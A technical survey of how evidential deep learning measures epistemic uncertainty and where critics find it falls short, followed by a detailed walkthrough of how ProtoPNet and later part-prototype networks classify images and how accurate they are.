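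The reference distribution also misses mistakes that every retrained classifier makes, because the spread is then zero even though all of them are wrong. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) describes a later argument by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman that splits epistemic uncertainty into variance, which is this spread, and bias, which is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. They consider many popular estimation methods incomplete because they omit the bias. A mismatch with the reference therefore shows that an evidential network does not measure the variance, but a match would not show that it measures all of the epistemic uncertainty.

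### What the evidence converges to

Shen and colleagues (2024) asked what evidential networks learn instead, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They showed that many evidential losses amount to fitting the network's Dirichlet distribution to a fixed target. The averaged cross-entropy loss makes this easy to see if the penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the whole predicted distribution to the flat one. (Sensoy and colleagues' penalty differs in that it leaves out the correct class.) If q_k is the true probability of class k for an input, the loss is lowest at

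α_k = 1 + q_k / λ

The q_k sum to one, so the total evidence is 1/λ for every input, and the developer sets it by choosing λ. It is 10 units with λ = 0.1 and 100 with λ = 0.01, whether the training set has a thousand examples or a million. Epistemic uncertainty should disappear as the data grow without limit, but the vacuity settles at K/(K + 1/λ), which is 0.23 for three classes and λ = 0.1.

*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained on growing portions of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The original evidential network's epistemic uncertainty sometimes rose when it received more training data. Its accuracy also dropped at 5,000 examples, so unstable training may partly explain the rises in uncertainty.

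The fixed target applies only to inputs like those in the training set. For unfamiliar inputs, the evidence depends on how the network generalizes. Shen and colleagues use this to explain good results on out-of-distribution detection. They interpret evidential networks as energy-based detectors, which learn a score that is high on familiar data and can be lower elsewhere, either by chance or because of suitable extra training data. The link is direct when the Dirichlet parameters are exponentials of the logits, as in Prior Networks. Log S is then log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), the negative of the "energy" that some earlier detectors computed from ordinary classifiers. Such a score can separate familiar from unfamiliar images without measuring how much the network has learned about either. Shen and colleagues found that combining evidential training with uncertainty from several models helped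 but required more computation.

### Evidence that follows misclassification

In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), Davies, Cerutti and colleagues looked for the effect of the KL penalty in trained networks. They noted that the penalty is large when a network misclassifies an example. Misclassification is unavoidable where classes overlap, so the penalty should lower the evidence there and couple the epistemic measure to aleatoric uncertainty.

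They trained 90 LeNet networks on the MNIST digits, using the marginal-likelihood loss with the penalty. For each digit, they compared the average uncertainty with the recall, which is the share of that digit's images that the network classifies correctly. The correlation was −0.9975. They ran the same test on Prior Networks and EDL-GEN, two methods that train on out-of-distribution examples. EDL-GEN is an evidential method that creates its own examples by adding noise to encoded training images. The correlations for these methods were much weaker, at −0.40 and −0.49.

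In a second experiment, Davies and colleagues tested whether S can be used to predict the class. They trained simple classifiers, such as a decision tree, to predict each test example's correct class from S alone. An ideal measure of missing knowledge would help little, since missing knowledge can be high or low for inputs of any class.

| Task | Accuracy from S alone | Accuracy of the full network |
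|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 94.3 percent | 94.0 percent |
| Product reviews, positive or negative | 92.7 percent | 92.6 percent |
| Blog posts, gender of the writer | 77.5 percent | 77.0 percent |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 76.2 percent | 80.1 percent |
| MNIST, 10 digits | 37.9 percent | 98.1 percent |

S was nearly the same for all film reviews that the network put in the same class. A user who saw high vacuity would learn which class the network had chosen, but hardly anything about how familiar the review was. With Prior Networks, the accuracy from S alone fell to 55 percent on film reviews and 15 percent on MNIST, both close to chance.

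The experiments are stronger evidence for the coupling than for its cause. The network may have learned the digits with low recall badly, in which case higher epistemic uncertainty would be appropriate for them. Davies and colleagues also did not test the effect of removing the penalty alone, and the methods they compared differ in other ways too. The penalty remains a plausible explanation, because the single-input calculation above gives the same pattern and Chen and colleagues detected unfamiliar images better after removing it.

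### The score as a ranking signal

Many users of evidential networks only need to rank cases by uncertainty, for instance to pass the most doubtful ones to a person. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis defend their click model on this ground. They concede that there is no theoretical reason to expect their training method to arrive at the right width, and they cite Meinert and colleagues' argument that evidential deep learning is a useful heuristic and gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. Meinert also co-wrote the 2024 critique with Jürgens, which is compatible with that argument.

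Benchmarks can test the defence's claim. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, used shared code to compare 23 methods, including a plain softmax network, the original evidential network and Posterior Networks. They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ni and colleagues compared evidential methods on other image collections and on Mistral-7B, a language model from 2023 that they trained further on science questions. The table shows how well each method detected out-of-distribution inputs. R-EDL is an earlier version of Chen and colleagues' Re-EDL. The last four rows are averages over three sets of out-of-distribution inputs. Scores are comparable only within a row.

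| Training data | Measure | Softmax | Original evidential | R-EDL | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, similar unfamiliar images | AUROC | 77.7 | 73.5 | not tested | 78.3 |
| ImageNet, very different images | AUROC | 77.9 | 74.3 | not tested | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-10, very different images | AUROC | 91.2 | 89.0 | not tested | 92.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | AUPR | 73.5 | 72.0 | 74.6 | 76.3 |
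| CUB-200-2011, birds | AUPR | 62.4 | 63.8 | 71.0 | 69.2 |
| Stanford Dogs, breeds | AUPR | 80.9 | 81.8 | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| Science questions, language model | AUROC | 59.1 | 76.6 | 70.8 | 59.5 |

On ImageNet, the original evidential network did worse than a softmax network, which is not designed to represent epistemic uncertainty. Posterior Networks did even worse, at 54.7 and 56.4, not far above chance. The gap on CIFAR-10 is within the variation between runs, about two points for the evidential network. On birds and dogs, the original method was slightly ahead of softmax, and R-EDL was well ahead. The heuristic did best on the language model, where IB-EDL, a 2025 variant of the evidential method, averaged 88.9, while softmax and the ensemble both scored near 60.

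Hofman and colleagues also tested selective prediction, in which a system declines to answer on its most uncertain inputs. They averaged the accuracy on the remaining inputs over all possible rejection rates. On ImageNet the evidential network scored 0.907, softmax 0.927 and an ensemble 0.935.

A third test, active learning, looks far worse for the evidential network but is harder to interpret. The uncertainty score picks which examples people should label next, and the result is the average accuracy as the training set grows. On a table of measurements of handwritten letters, the evidential network averaged 0.177, compared with 0.934 for an ordinary network given randomly chosen examples. With accuracy that low, the evidential network mostly failed to learn the task, so the result is better evidence about its training than about whether the evidence score picks useful examples.

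Both comparisons have limits. Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the theoretical critiques, also co-wrote the *probly* benchmark, which tested the original evidential method but not its recent variants. The original method may be at a particular disadvantage on ImageNet, where adding 1 for each class adds 1,000 in total. Ni and colleagues were proposing a competing method, and they took the CIFAR results for the evidential methods from an earlier paper.

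Results for the same method can also differ widely between papers. Natural Posterior Networks, a successor to Posterior Networks, had AUROCs of 22 to 26 on CIFAR-10 in the first benchmark, which means that unfamiliar images usually received lower uncertainty than familiar ones. In the CIFAR-10 figures that Ni and colleagues reproduce, the same method reached AUPRs of 85 to 87 and was among the better ones. The two papers used different network architectures and different measures, but the reversal in ranking is still surprising. The evidence score can thus rank inputs well by how unfamiliar they are, but a developer has to verify this for the particular network and data, and the score should at least beat softmax.

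### Two proposed repairs

Hoarau proposes a test called epistemic calibration for models that output a distribution over probabilities. Ordinary calibration requires that about 70 percent of the inputs given a probability of 0.7 belong to the class. Suppose half of these inputs have high evidence and 85 percent of them belong to the class, while the other half have low evidence and 55 percent belong. The average is 70 percent, so the model passes ordinary calibration. Epistemic calibration is stricter because it requires the frequency to match the predicted probability among inputs that receive the same distribution. The model fails this test because neither half has a frequency of 70 percent.

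Hoarau also states the criterion in terms of variance. Take all inputs that receive a certain distribution, and let r be the share that belong to the class. If one draws probabilities φ from the distribution, their average squared distance from r should equal the variance that the distribution reports. The average squared distance can be written as

E[(r − φ)²] = variance + (r − mean)²

so the two sides agree exactly when r equals the mean. This makes the criterion weaker than the wording suggests. A network that gives parameters of (7, 3) to every input in a group passes if 70 percent of them belong to the class, and so does a network that gives (700, 300) to the same inputs. The second reports a hundred times the Dirichlet strength, and the test cannot tell which amount is right. It has the same blind spot as the losses, since it relies on labels and labels carry information only about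 the mean.

Epistemic calibration is still a useful check on whether low-evidence predictions contain errors that the class probabilities should have reflected. Hoarau proves that when a model passes, the width of its distribution adds no information about the label beyond the mean. In tests on CIFAR-10, recast as ten yes-or-no tasks, methods that randomly disable parts of a network were well calibrated in this sense, while random forests were poorly calibrated. The main experiments did not include evidential networks, and the criterion applies only to two-class problems.

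Ni and colleagues change the training instead. Their method, DAPPr, replaces probability with possibility theory, in which each option gets a plausibility between 0 and 1 and the most plausible option gets 1. The plausibilities need not add up to a fixed total, so a plausibility of 1 for every option represents complete ignorance.

1. A setting of the network's weights is plausible to the extent that it fits the training data as well as the best setting does.
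2. A prediction for an input is as plausible as the most plausible setting of the weights that produces it.
3. A second network learns to output Dirichlet parameters whose plausibilities do not exceed those from step 2. Training corrects it at the prediction where it exceeds them most.

In principle, step 2 accounts for the amount of data. If ten people have given the same image the same label, a prediction that gives this class a probability of 0.5 has a plausibility of about 0.5¹⁰, or 0.001. With one label, the plausibility is 0.5. But computing step 2 exactly is infeasible, so Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can change its prediction for one training image without affecting the others. The plausibility of a prediction for a training image then depends only on that image's label. This makes training practical, but the target no longer depends on the number of similar examples,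 which was the objection to the evidential losses.

The simplified loss can also drive the evidence up without limit, so DAPPr needs a penalty too. It uses the sum of the squared Dirichlet parameters of the wrong classes. On the bird photographs, this penalty raised the average score for detecting unfamiliar images from 53.7 to 72.2. With Sensoy and colleagues' KL penalty instead, the score was 61.5.

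DAPPr performs well in the published tests. It averaged 91.9 on the language-model task and slightly beat R-EDL on birds and dogs, with better classification accuracy on both. Its uncertainty fell steadily as the CIFAR-100 training set grew, while the original evidential network's uncertainty sometimes rose. These results make DAPPr a promising detector, but they don't show that its evidence has the right size, because the tests did not compare it with the kind of reference distribution that Jürgens and colleagues used.

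### What "little evidence" can still mean

Taken most literally, a low score means that the features the network extracted from the input produced small outputs for every class. This reading is true by definition and faithful to how the network reached its output, but it does not explain why the outputs are small.

The score can also be used to compare inputs. If a developer has tested a network on relevant unfamiliar inputs and found that the score separates them from ordinary ones, an unusually low score is a reason to have a person review the case. Scores are comparable only within one trained network, because λ and other training choices change the scale, so a vacuity of 0.3 may be normal for one network and unusually high for another.

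A vacuity of 0.7 does not mean that 70 percent of the information needed for a decision is missing, or that more training examples would help. The standard penalty produces the same value for an input whose class is ambiguous, even after training on many similar examples. High evidence does not prove knowledge either, because the loss keeps rewarding more evidence on easy training images without limit and does not control evidence on unfamiliar ones.

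Most users would probably take a low evidence score to mean that the network has seen few examples like the input. That reading is justified only if the network computes evidence from some record of the examples it has seen, for instance by measuring the input's distance to stored prototypes, and if its latent space keeps unfamiliar inputs away from those prototypes.

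## How a part-prototype network classifies an image

The distances a prototype network uses to classify an image can explain the classification only if a person can see what each prototype stands for. Designers therefore need a way to turn each prototype, which is a learned vector, into a picture.

### Whole-image prototypes and their decoder

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used an autoencoder to classify images. Its encoder compresses an image into a short feature vector, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. For the MNIST digits, the encoder reduced each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers, and the network learned 15 prototypes, each also 40 numbers long. To classify a digit, the network computed the squared distance from the digit's feature vector to each prototype, formed ten weighted sums of these distances, one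 per class, and applied softmax. The prototypes lie in the same latent space as the encoded images, so the decoder can turn them into pictures too.

Training for accuracy alone would not make the decoded prototypes look like digits, so Li and colleagues added two terms to the training loss. The first is the squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, averaged over the prototypes, and it keeps the prototypes close to real images. The second is the squared distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype, averaged over the images, and it spreads the prototypes out. They showed the effect of these terms with a network that classified computer-generated pictures of cars by viewing angle. Without the first term, the decoded prototypes did not look like real cars, and without the second, some prototypes were nearly the same.

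The prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests. The network classified 99.22 percent of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 99.23 percent for an ordinary network of similar size. On the cars, it classified 93.5 percent correctly, compared with 94.2 percent for a version without the interpretable parts, a difference of one picture in a test set of 154.

A prototype's decoded picture did not always show which class the prototype supported most. The network multiplies the distance to each prototype by a weight for each class, so a prototype supports a class when that weight is negative, because a larger distance then lowers the class's score. Most prototypes had their most negative weight for the digit they resembled. However, one that looked like a 2 had a weight of −2.69 for class 2, −4.14 for class 8 and −4.82 for class 7, so it supported 7 and 8 more strongly than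 2.

The decoder was a bigger problem. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report that it fails to produce realistic prototypes when the training images are natural photographs. The earlier results suggest that this is because it loses detail. All the decoded cars had the same average colour, and garments decoded from small greyscale pictures lacked features such as stripes and collars. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned which information matters for the task. That is reasonable when the task is to identify a car's viewing angle, but two species of sparrow may differ only in such details.

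### From a photograph to prototype activations

Chen and colleagues removed the decoder in their prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. Each prototype represents part of an image, and by the end of training it is identical to the feature vector of a patch in a training photograph, so that patch can be shown as the prototype's picture. The explanation is meant to resemble that of an ornithologist who identifies a sparrow by pointing to its head and wing bars. Training requires only a species label for each bird, not labels for its parts.

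The feature extractor is an ordinary image network, already trained on ImageNet, with two small layers added at the end. It converts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 feature vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Every prototype has the same length as one of these vectors. Chen and colleagues gave each of the 200 bird species in CUB-200-2011 ten prototypes, so the network has 2,000 in total. For each prototype it performs three steps:

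1. It computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 feature vectors.
2. It converts each squared distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero.
3. It keeps the largest of the 49 scores as the prototype activation.

With ε = 0.0001, the formula gives these values:

| Squared distance | Similarity score |
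|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.002 | 6.17 |
| 0.02 | 3.93 |
| 0.3 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The score is always positive and falls toward zero as the distance grows. A tenfold reduction in the squared distance adds 2.2 points when it starts at 0.02 but only 0.6 when it starts at 10, so the score rises most sharply for very close matches. Some later networks use other measures of similarity. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues compared the angle between the vectors and found that this makes ProtoPNet less sensitive to its training settings.

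Taking the maximum lets a prototype for a bird's head match the head anywhere in the photograph. It also means that only one of the 49 grid cells determines each activation, so a second good match adds nothing. Some cell always has the highest score, even if the part is missing from the image. The network can therefore highlight a "best match" for every prototype, and only the size of the activation indicates whether the match is close.

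### From activations to class scores

The last layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results for each class. The weights start at 1 between a prototype and its own class, and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class.

Suppose that there are two classes with one prototype each, and that the closest patches in an image have squared distances of 0.02 from the first prototype and 0.3 from the second. The activations are 3.93 and 1.47. The class scores are then

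- class 1: 1 × 3.93 − 0.5 × 1.47 = 3.19
- class 2: 1 × 1.47 − 0.5 × 3.93 = −0.50

and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The activations are close to those in an illustration by Chen and colleagues, where a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 on the prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

With ten prototypes per class, the same calculation gives a longer scoring sheet. *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows such a sheet from a ProtoPNet that classified a bird as a European goldfinch. The three largest contributions were as follows.

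| Part shown in the picture | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 4.439 | 1.185 | 5.260 |
| Wing | 4.134 | 1.231 | 5.089 |
| Wing | 3.842 | 1.191 | 4.575 |

These three rows account for 45 percent of the goldfinch's total score of 33.216. The weights are no longer exactly 1 because the final stage of training adjusts them.

Activations closely resemble evidence in evidential deep learning because they are non-negative, add up, and are small when an image is far from every prototype. But ProtoPNet passes its class scores to softmax, which discards their overall level. If the squared distances in the two-class example were 0.084 and 10, the activations would be 2.56 and 0.10. The total support would be much lower, but the probabilities would still be 0.98 and 0.02.

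### Learning the latent space

Training has three stages, which Chen and colleagues allow to repeat. The first adjusts the feature extractor and the prototypes together, with the last-layer weights fixed at 1 and −0.5. Its loss has three terms:

L = cross-entropy + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

The cluster cost is the average, over all training images, of the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of its class. Lowering it pulls at least one patch of each image toward a prototype of the correct class. The separation cost is the negative of the same average, computed with the prototypes of other classes, so lowering it pushes patches away from the wrong prototypes. If the image in the example belongs to class 1, it contributes 0.02 to the cluster cost and −0.3 to the separation cost.

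These costs are meant to produce prototypes that are typical of one species and absent from the others. A prototype for a plain brown wing would match birds of many species, which would raise both the separation cost and the cross-entropy. But no term in the loss refers to heads, wings or any other part of a bird. The cluster cost is low if a single prototype of the class matches well, so it doesn't require the class's ten prototypes to cover different parts. In the goldfinch example above, the top three prototypes all showed the wing.

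Chen and colleagues also credit the negative weights with helping to separate the classes. A short calculation suggests that their role in the first stage is smaller than it appears. Let A_k be the sum of the activations of class k's own prototypes, and T the sum over all prototypes. The score of class k is

A_k − 0.5 × (T − A_k) = 1.5 × A_k − 0.5 × T

and because T is the same for every class, softmax cancels it. The probabilities are exactly those that weights of 1.5 and 0 would give. A match with a wrong prototype lowers the probability of the correct class in either case, since it raises the score of a competitor.

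### Projection onto real patches

After the first stage, a prototype is a vector that may not match any real image patch. The second stage, projection, which Chen and colleagues call a "push", replaces it with the feature vector of the nearest patch from its class's training images. The prototype and that patch are then the same point in latent space, so the prototype can be shown as the patch, without a decoder.

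Moving the prototypes can change predictions. If projection raised the squared distance to the first prototype in the example from 0.02 to 0.03, the activation would fall from 3.93 to 3.53. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem that limits the effect on images that the network classified correctly before projection. It makes four assumptions, in which δ is a number between 0 and 1:

- The patch of the image that was nearest to each prototype before projection is still the nearest one afterward.
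- Each prototype moves only a small fraction of its distance to that patch. With δ = 0.5, the limit is about 22 percent for prototypes of the correct class and slightly under 18 percent for the others. The nearest patches must also lie within a distance of √(1 − δ), or 0.71, of the correct class's prototypes.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m.
- The last-layer weights are 1 between a prototype and its own class and 0 otherwise.

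Under these assumptions, the score of the correct class falls by at most

Δ = m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. If the top two scores were at least 2Δ apart before projection, the predicted class does not change.

Chen and colleagues summarise this as a guarantee for examples that the network predicted correctly "with some confidence", but the required confidence is very high. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class Δ is more than 10 × log 2, or 6.9, however little the prototypes move. The top two scores must then differ by more than 13.8, so under softmax the correct class must have had over a million times the probability of the runner-up. The theorem does not cover less certain images, although projection may well be harmless for them too.

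The assumption about the weights is less restrictive than it seems, because the initial weights of 1 and −0.5 rank the classes in the same order as weights of 1 and 0, as the calculation with A_k and T shows. This may no longer hold after the last stage adjusts the weights, so the theorem does not directly cover a second round of projection.

The second assumption excludes some images that projection helps. If an image supplies the patch that becomes a prototype of its class, the prototype moves the whole distance to that patch. This move is far beyond the limit, but it raises the activation to its maximum. The theorem is best read as a sufficient condition for unchanged predictions, so a developer still has to measure accuracy before and after projection.

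### Adjusting the last layer

The third stage freezes the feature extractor and the prototypes and trains only the last-layer weights. Its loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that connect each prototype to classes other than its own. The penalty moves these weights from their starting value of −0.5 toward zero. With everything else fixed, the problem is convex, so any minimum the training finds is global.

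Chen and colleagues want weights near zero because a negative weight represents reasoning by exclusion, such as "this bird is a goldfinch because it lacks the head of a sparrow." Such explanations are harder to read, and a full account would have to list up to 1,990 prototypes of other species for each score. In the two-class example, removing the negative weights and leaving the others at 1 would give scores of 3.93 and 1.47 and a probability of 0.92 for class 1. Chen and colleagues report that this stage improves accuracy without changing the latent space.

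Some prototypes represent the background instead of part of the bird. The training patches nearest to a background prototype usually come from several species, while those nearest to a useful prototype mostly come from that prototype's species. Chen and colleagues use this difference to remove background prototypes automatically after training.

### How the pictures are made

An explanation from ProtoPNet contains a picture of each prototype and a heat map that highlights the matching region of the new image. Both come from the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores that the network computes before taking the maximum.

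To make the heat map, Chen and colleagues enlarge this grid to the size of the photograph, filling in intermediate values, and lay it over the image in colour. Each grid cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The method assumes that a cell's feature vector describes the pixels at the same position in the photograph, but later tests have challenged this.

The prototype picture comes from the training photograph that supplied the patch. The finished network processes this photograph, and the prototype's grid of scores is enlarged in the same way. The picture is the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel whose value reaches the 95th percentile. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, about 2,500 pixels reach that threshold, so the rectangle covers at least two and a half times the area of one grid cell, approximately, even though the prototype equals the feature vector of a single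 cell. Changing the percentile would show more or less of the bird without changing any prediction.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the network identifies a red-bellied woodpecker. One prototype matches the head with an activation of 6.499, and another matches the wing with 4.392. If ε is 0.0001, these activations correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. The explanation shows each prototype picture next to the matching region, with the activation, the weight and their product. It also shows the same information for a competing species.

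### Accuracy against ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six feature extractors from three families of image networks, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. They compared each version with the same network without prototypes, trained on the same photographs. They also tested ProtoPNet on Stanford Cars, which has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. The table shows the percentage accuracies that Chen and colleagues reported for the birds and Wang and colleagues reported for the cars.

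| Feature extractor | Birds, ProtoPNet | Birds, ordinary | Cars, ProtoPNet | Cars, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | 88.3 | 87.3 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | 89.4 | 88.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 88.8 | 92.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 92.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 92.5 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, ProtoPNet was ahead with the VGG networks and behind with the others, by up to 3.5 points on birds and 4.3 on cars. Chen and colleagues had reported a gap of at most 3 points on cars. With DenseNet-121 on birds, ProtoPNet was 0.3 points behind in Chen and colleagues' tests and 2.8 behind in Wang and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues were proposing a competing network, but their figures don't consistently disadvantage ProtoPNet, since its lead with VGG-16 was larger in their tests, at 3.9 points.

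The bird results come from photographs cropped to the bird using boxes supplied in the dataset. On full photographs, the three versions that Chen and colleagues tested reached 72.7 to 75.7 percent accuracy, between 4 and 6 points less than on cropped ones. Adding those three networks' class scores together raised accuracy to 80.8 percent. A combination of three networks on cropped photographs reached 84.8 percent, close to the 85.1 percent of a strong ordinary network of the time. The combined score is still a sum of weighted activations, but a user would have to read 30 rows per species instead of ten.

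Adding prototypes reduced accuracy more in vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, paired ProtoPNet with three of them and measured accuracies of 76.0 to 78.1 percent on the birds, compared with 81.2 to 82.5 percent without prototypes. Later prototype networks have matched or beaten the ordinary networks in several of the same comparisons, so all these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

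### What is transparent by construction

Chen and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's reasoning process as transparent. This is strictly true of the step from activations to class scores. Each score is a weighted sum of activations, with no added constant, and the image affects the scores only through the activations. Anyone with all the activations and weights can recompute every class score by hand and work out exactly how much a score would change if one activation were zero.

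The step from feature vectors to activations is also simple arithmetic, but it is harder to interpret. A distance of 0.02 summarises the differences between two lists of at least 128 numbers, none of which has an assigned meaning.

The feature extractor is a "black-box network", as Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller put it in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), and it holds about 97 percent of the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues count 22.02 million parameters in a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-34. The 2,000 prototypes, with 128 numbers each, account for only 256,000 of these, and the last layer for another 400,000. The feature extractor's parameters determine where each patch lies in latent space, and therefore which patches count as similar. Two patches can be close there without sharing any feature that a person would recognise (*This Looks Like That… Does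 it?*, 2021).

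## How later prototype networks changed the design

Later prototype networks kept ProtoPNet's basic sequence of a feature extractor, a prototype layer and a simple final step that computes the class scores. Most of the changes are in how the network compares patches with prototypes and combines the results. The table lists the main designs, with figures that *ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) compiled for CUB-200-2011 and Stanford Cars. The third column gives the number of prototypes needed to explain the score of one bird species.

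| Network | Main change | Prototypes per explanation | Birds, accuracy | Cars, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | starting point | 10 | 79.2 | 86.1 |
| ProtoPShare | merges similar prototypes after training | 400 | 74.7 | 86.4 |
| ProtoPool | classes draw on a common pool | 202 | 80.3 | 88.9 |
| ProtoTree | decision tree of prototype matches | 8.3 | 82.2 | 86.6 |
| PIP-Net | sparse scoring sheet without negative weights | 12 | 82.0 | 86.5 |
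| Deformable ProtoPNet | prototypes with movable parts | 54 | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| ProtoSolo | only the best match per class counts | 1 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

The accuracies are only roughly comparable. ProtoTree's 82.2 percent matches the figure that *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024) lists for uncropped photographs and a feature extractor pretrained on wildlife pictures. Peng and colleagues cropped their photographs and pretrained on ImageNet instead.

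### Sharing prototypes between classes

ProtoPNet gives every class its own prototypes, even though many bird species have similar wings or beaks. Elhadri and colleagues say this causes redundancy, because some parts distinguish groups of classes rather than single classes. ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes with similar meanings, so several classes can share one. Merging adds a step after training, and ProtoPShare's accuracy on birds in the table is 4.5 points below ProtoPNet's.

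ProtoPool learns which classes share which prototypes during training. Each class has a fixed number of slots, and each slot starts as a probability distribution over the whole pool of prototypes. A slot's score is the average of the prototypes' activations, weighted by that distribution. Training adds random noise to the distributions at first and then reduces it, until each slot settles on one prototype. An extra loss term penalizes assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same class.

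ProtoPool also changes the activation by subtracting a prototype's average similarity over the image from its maximum. If the best cell scores 3.9 and the average is 3.5, the activation is 0.4, but with an average of 0.5 it is 3.4. A prototype that matches the whole image equally well therefore gets a low activation.

Sharing prototypes reduces the total number in the network much more than it shortens a single explanation. Schlinge and colleagues used 205 prototypes for ProtoPool on the bird dataset and 2,000 for ProtoPNet. The 202 in the table is probably also the size of the whole pool, since a class uses only as many prototypes as it has slots.

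### Decision trees and scoring sheets

ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each internal node holds one prototype and has a "present" branch and an "absent" branch. The tree is soft, so an image passes down both branches in proportion to the strength of the match, and each leaf contributes according to the weight that reaches it. A user can read the main path as a series of about eight yes-or-no matches. If 0.96 of the weight takes the main branch at each of eight nodes, the path carries 0.96⁸, or about 0.72, of the total, and the remaining 0.28 goes to other leaves. The "absent" branches also bring back reasoning by exclusion, which ProtoPNet's designers had tried to remove.

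PIP-Net keeps the weighted sum but has no separate prototype vectors. Its feature extractor produces a grid of feature vectors, and each entry in a vector corresponds to one prototype. Within each grid cell, softmax makes the entries sum to one, which pushes the cell toward a single prototype. A prototype's activation is its largest softmax value in any cell, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The weights in PIP-Net's last layer cannot be negative, and most are zero. Suppose a class has three prototypes with weights of 4, 3 and 2, and their activations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0. The class score is then 3.6 + 2.4 + 0 = 6. If an image matches no prototype that has a nonzero weight, every class scores close to zero, and the network can abstain.

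The network may still fail to abstain on an unfamiliar image, because the shares in each cell must sum to one whatever the cell contains. The class scores stay low only if the shares for an unfamiliar patch are spread thinly across prototypes or go to prototypes with no class weight. Softmax also discards the overall level of the numbers in a cell, as it does with logits, so a weak response can produce the same activation as a strong one.

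PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without class labels. It creates two altered versions of a training image, and the loss is lower when corresponding patches are assigned to the same prototype. The network could achieve this by assigning every patch to one prototype, so another loss term pushes each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of images. Training adds the classification loss only after this stage.

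The purity of PIP-Net's prototypes, meaning the share of a prototype's patches that show the same body part, depends strongly on the feature extractor. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) cites a purity of 0.92 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent image network, and 0.63 with the older ResNet-50. The paper's own method lets users split prototypes that mix several features.

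### Deciding from one prototype

ProtoSolo gives each class ten prototypes but uses only the best match to score the class. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a photograph of a Laysan albatross has a similarity of 4.99 to the best albatross prototype and 1.92 to the best western gull prototype. The class scores are 15.89 for the Laysan albatross and 5.11 for the western gull. A single comparison is enough to explain each score because the weights between different classes are almost zero.

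When Peng and colleagues let only the best of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes count, with no other change, its accuracy on birds fell from 79.2 to 72.4 percent. They recovered 2.4 points by changing what the network compares. A ProtoPNet prototype corresponds to one grid cell and has a value for every channel, meaning each pattern the feature extractor detects. ProtoSolo instead uses prototypes that map where a single channel responds across the full 7 by 7 grid.

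The new prototypes are harder to interpret than they seem. The similarity score uses whichever of the image's 64 channels has the most similar map, so a prototype is not tied to one channel. It could match one pattern in one photograph and a different pattern in the next, as long as both occur in the same places. A prototype may represent where patterns occur in the image more than it represents a part of a bird.

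ProtoSolo matches the accuracy of the best interpretable methods only on cars, although Peng and colleagues make the claim more generally. Its accuracy on cars may come partly from omitting projection onto real training patches. Without projection, ProtoPNet's accuracy on cars rose from 86.1 to 89.9 percent, slightly above ProtoSolo's 89.5.

Without projection, the displayed pictures match the prototypes less exactly. ProtoSolo's pictures remained close because its prototypes were, on average, within 0.01 of the nearest training map. For ProtoPNet, the average distance to the nearest training patch was 1.36. A patch at that distance would score only 0.43 on the prototype it is meant to show, compared with the maximum of about 9.2 after projection.

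### Cosine similarity and movable parts

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For a patch vector z and a prototype p, it is

cos(z, p) = (z · p) / (‖z‖ × ‖p‖)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If z is ten times as long as p but has the same direction, the cosine is still 1, although the Euclidean distance is large. The change discards any information that the length may carry about how strongly the patch activated the feature extractor.

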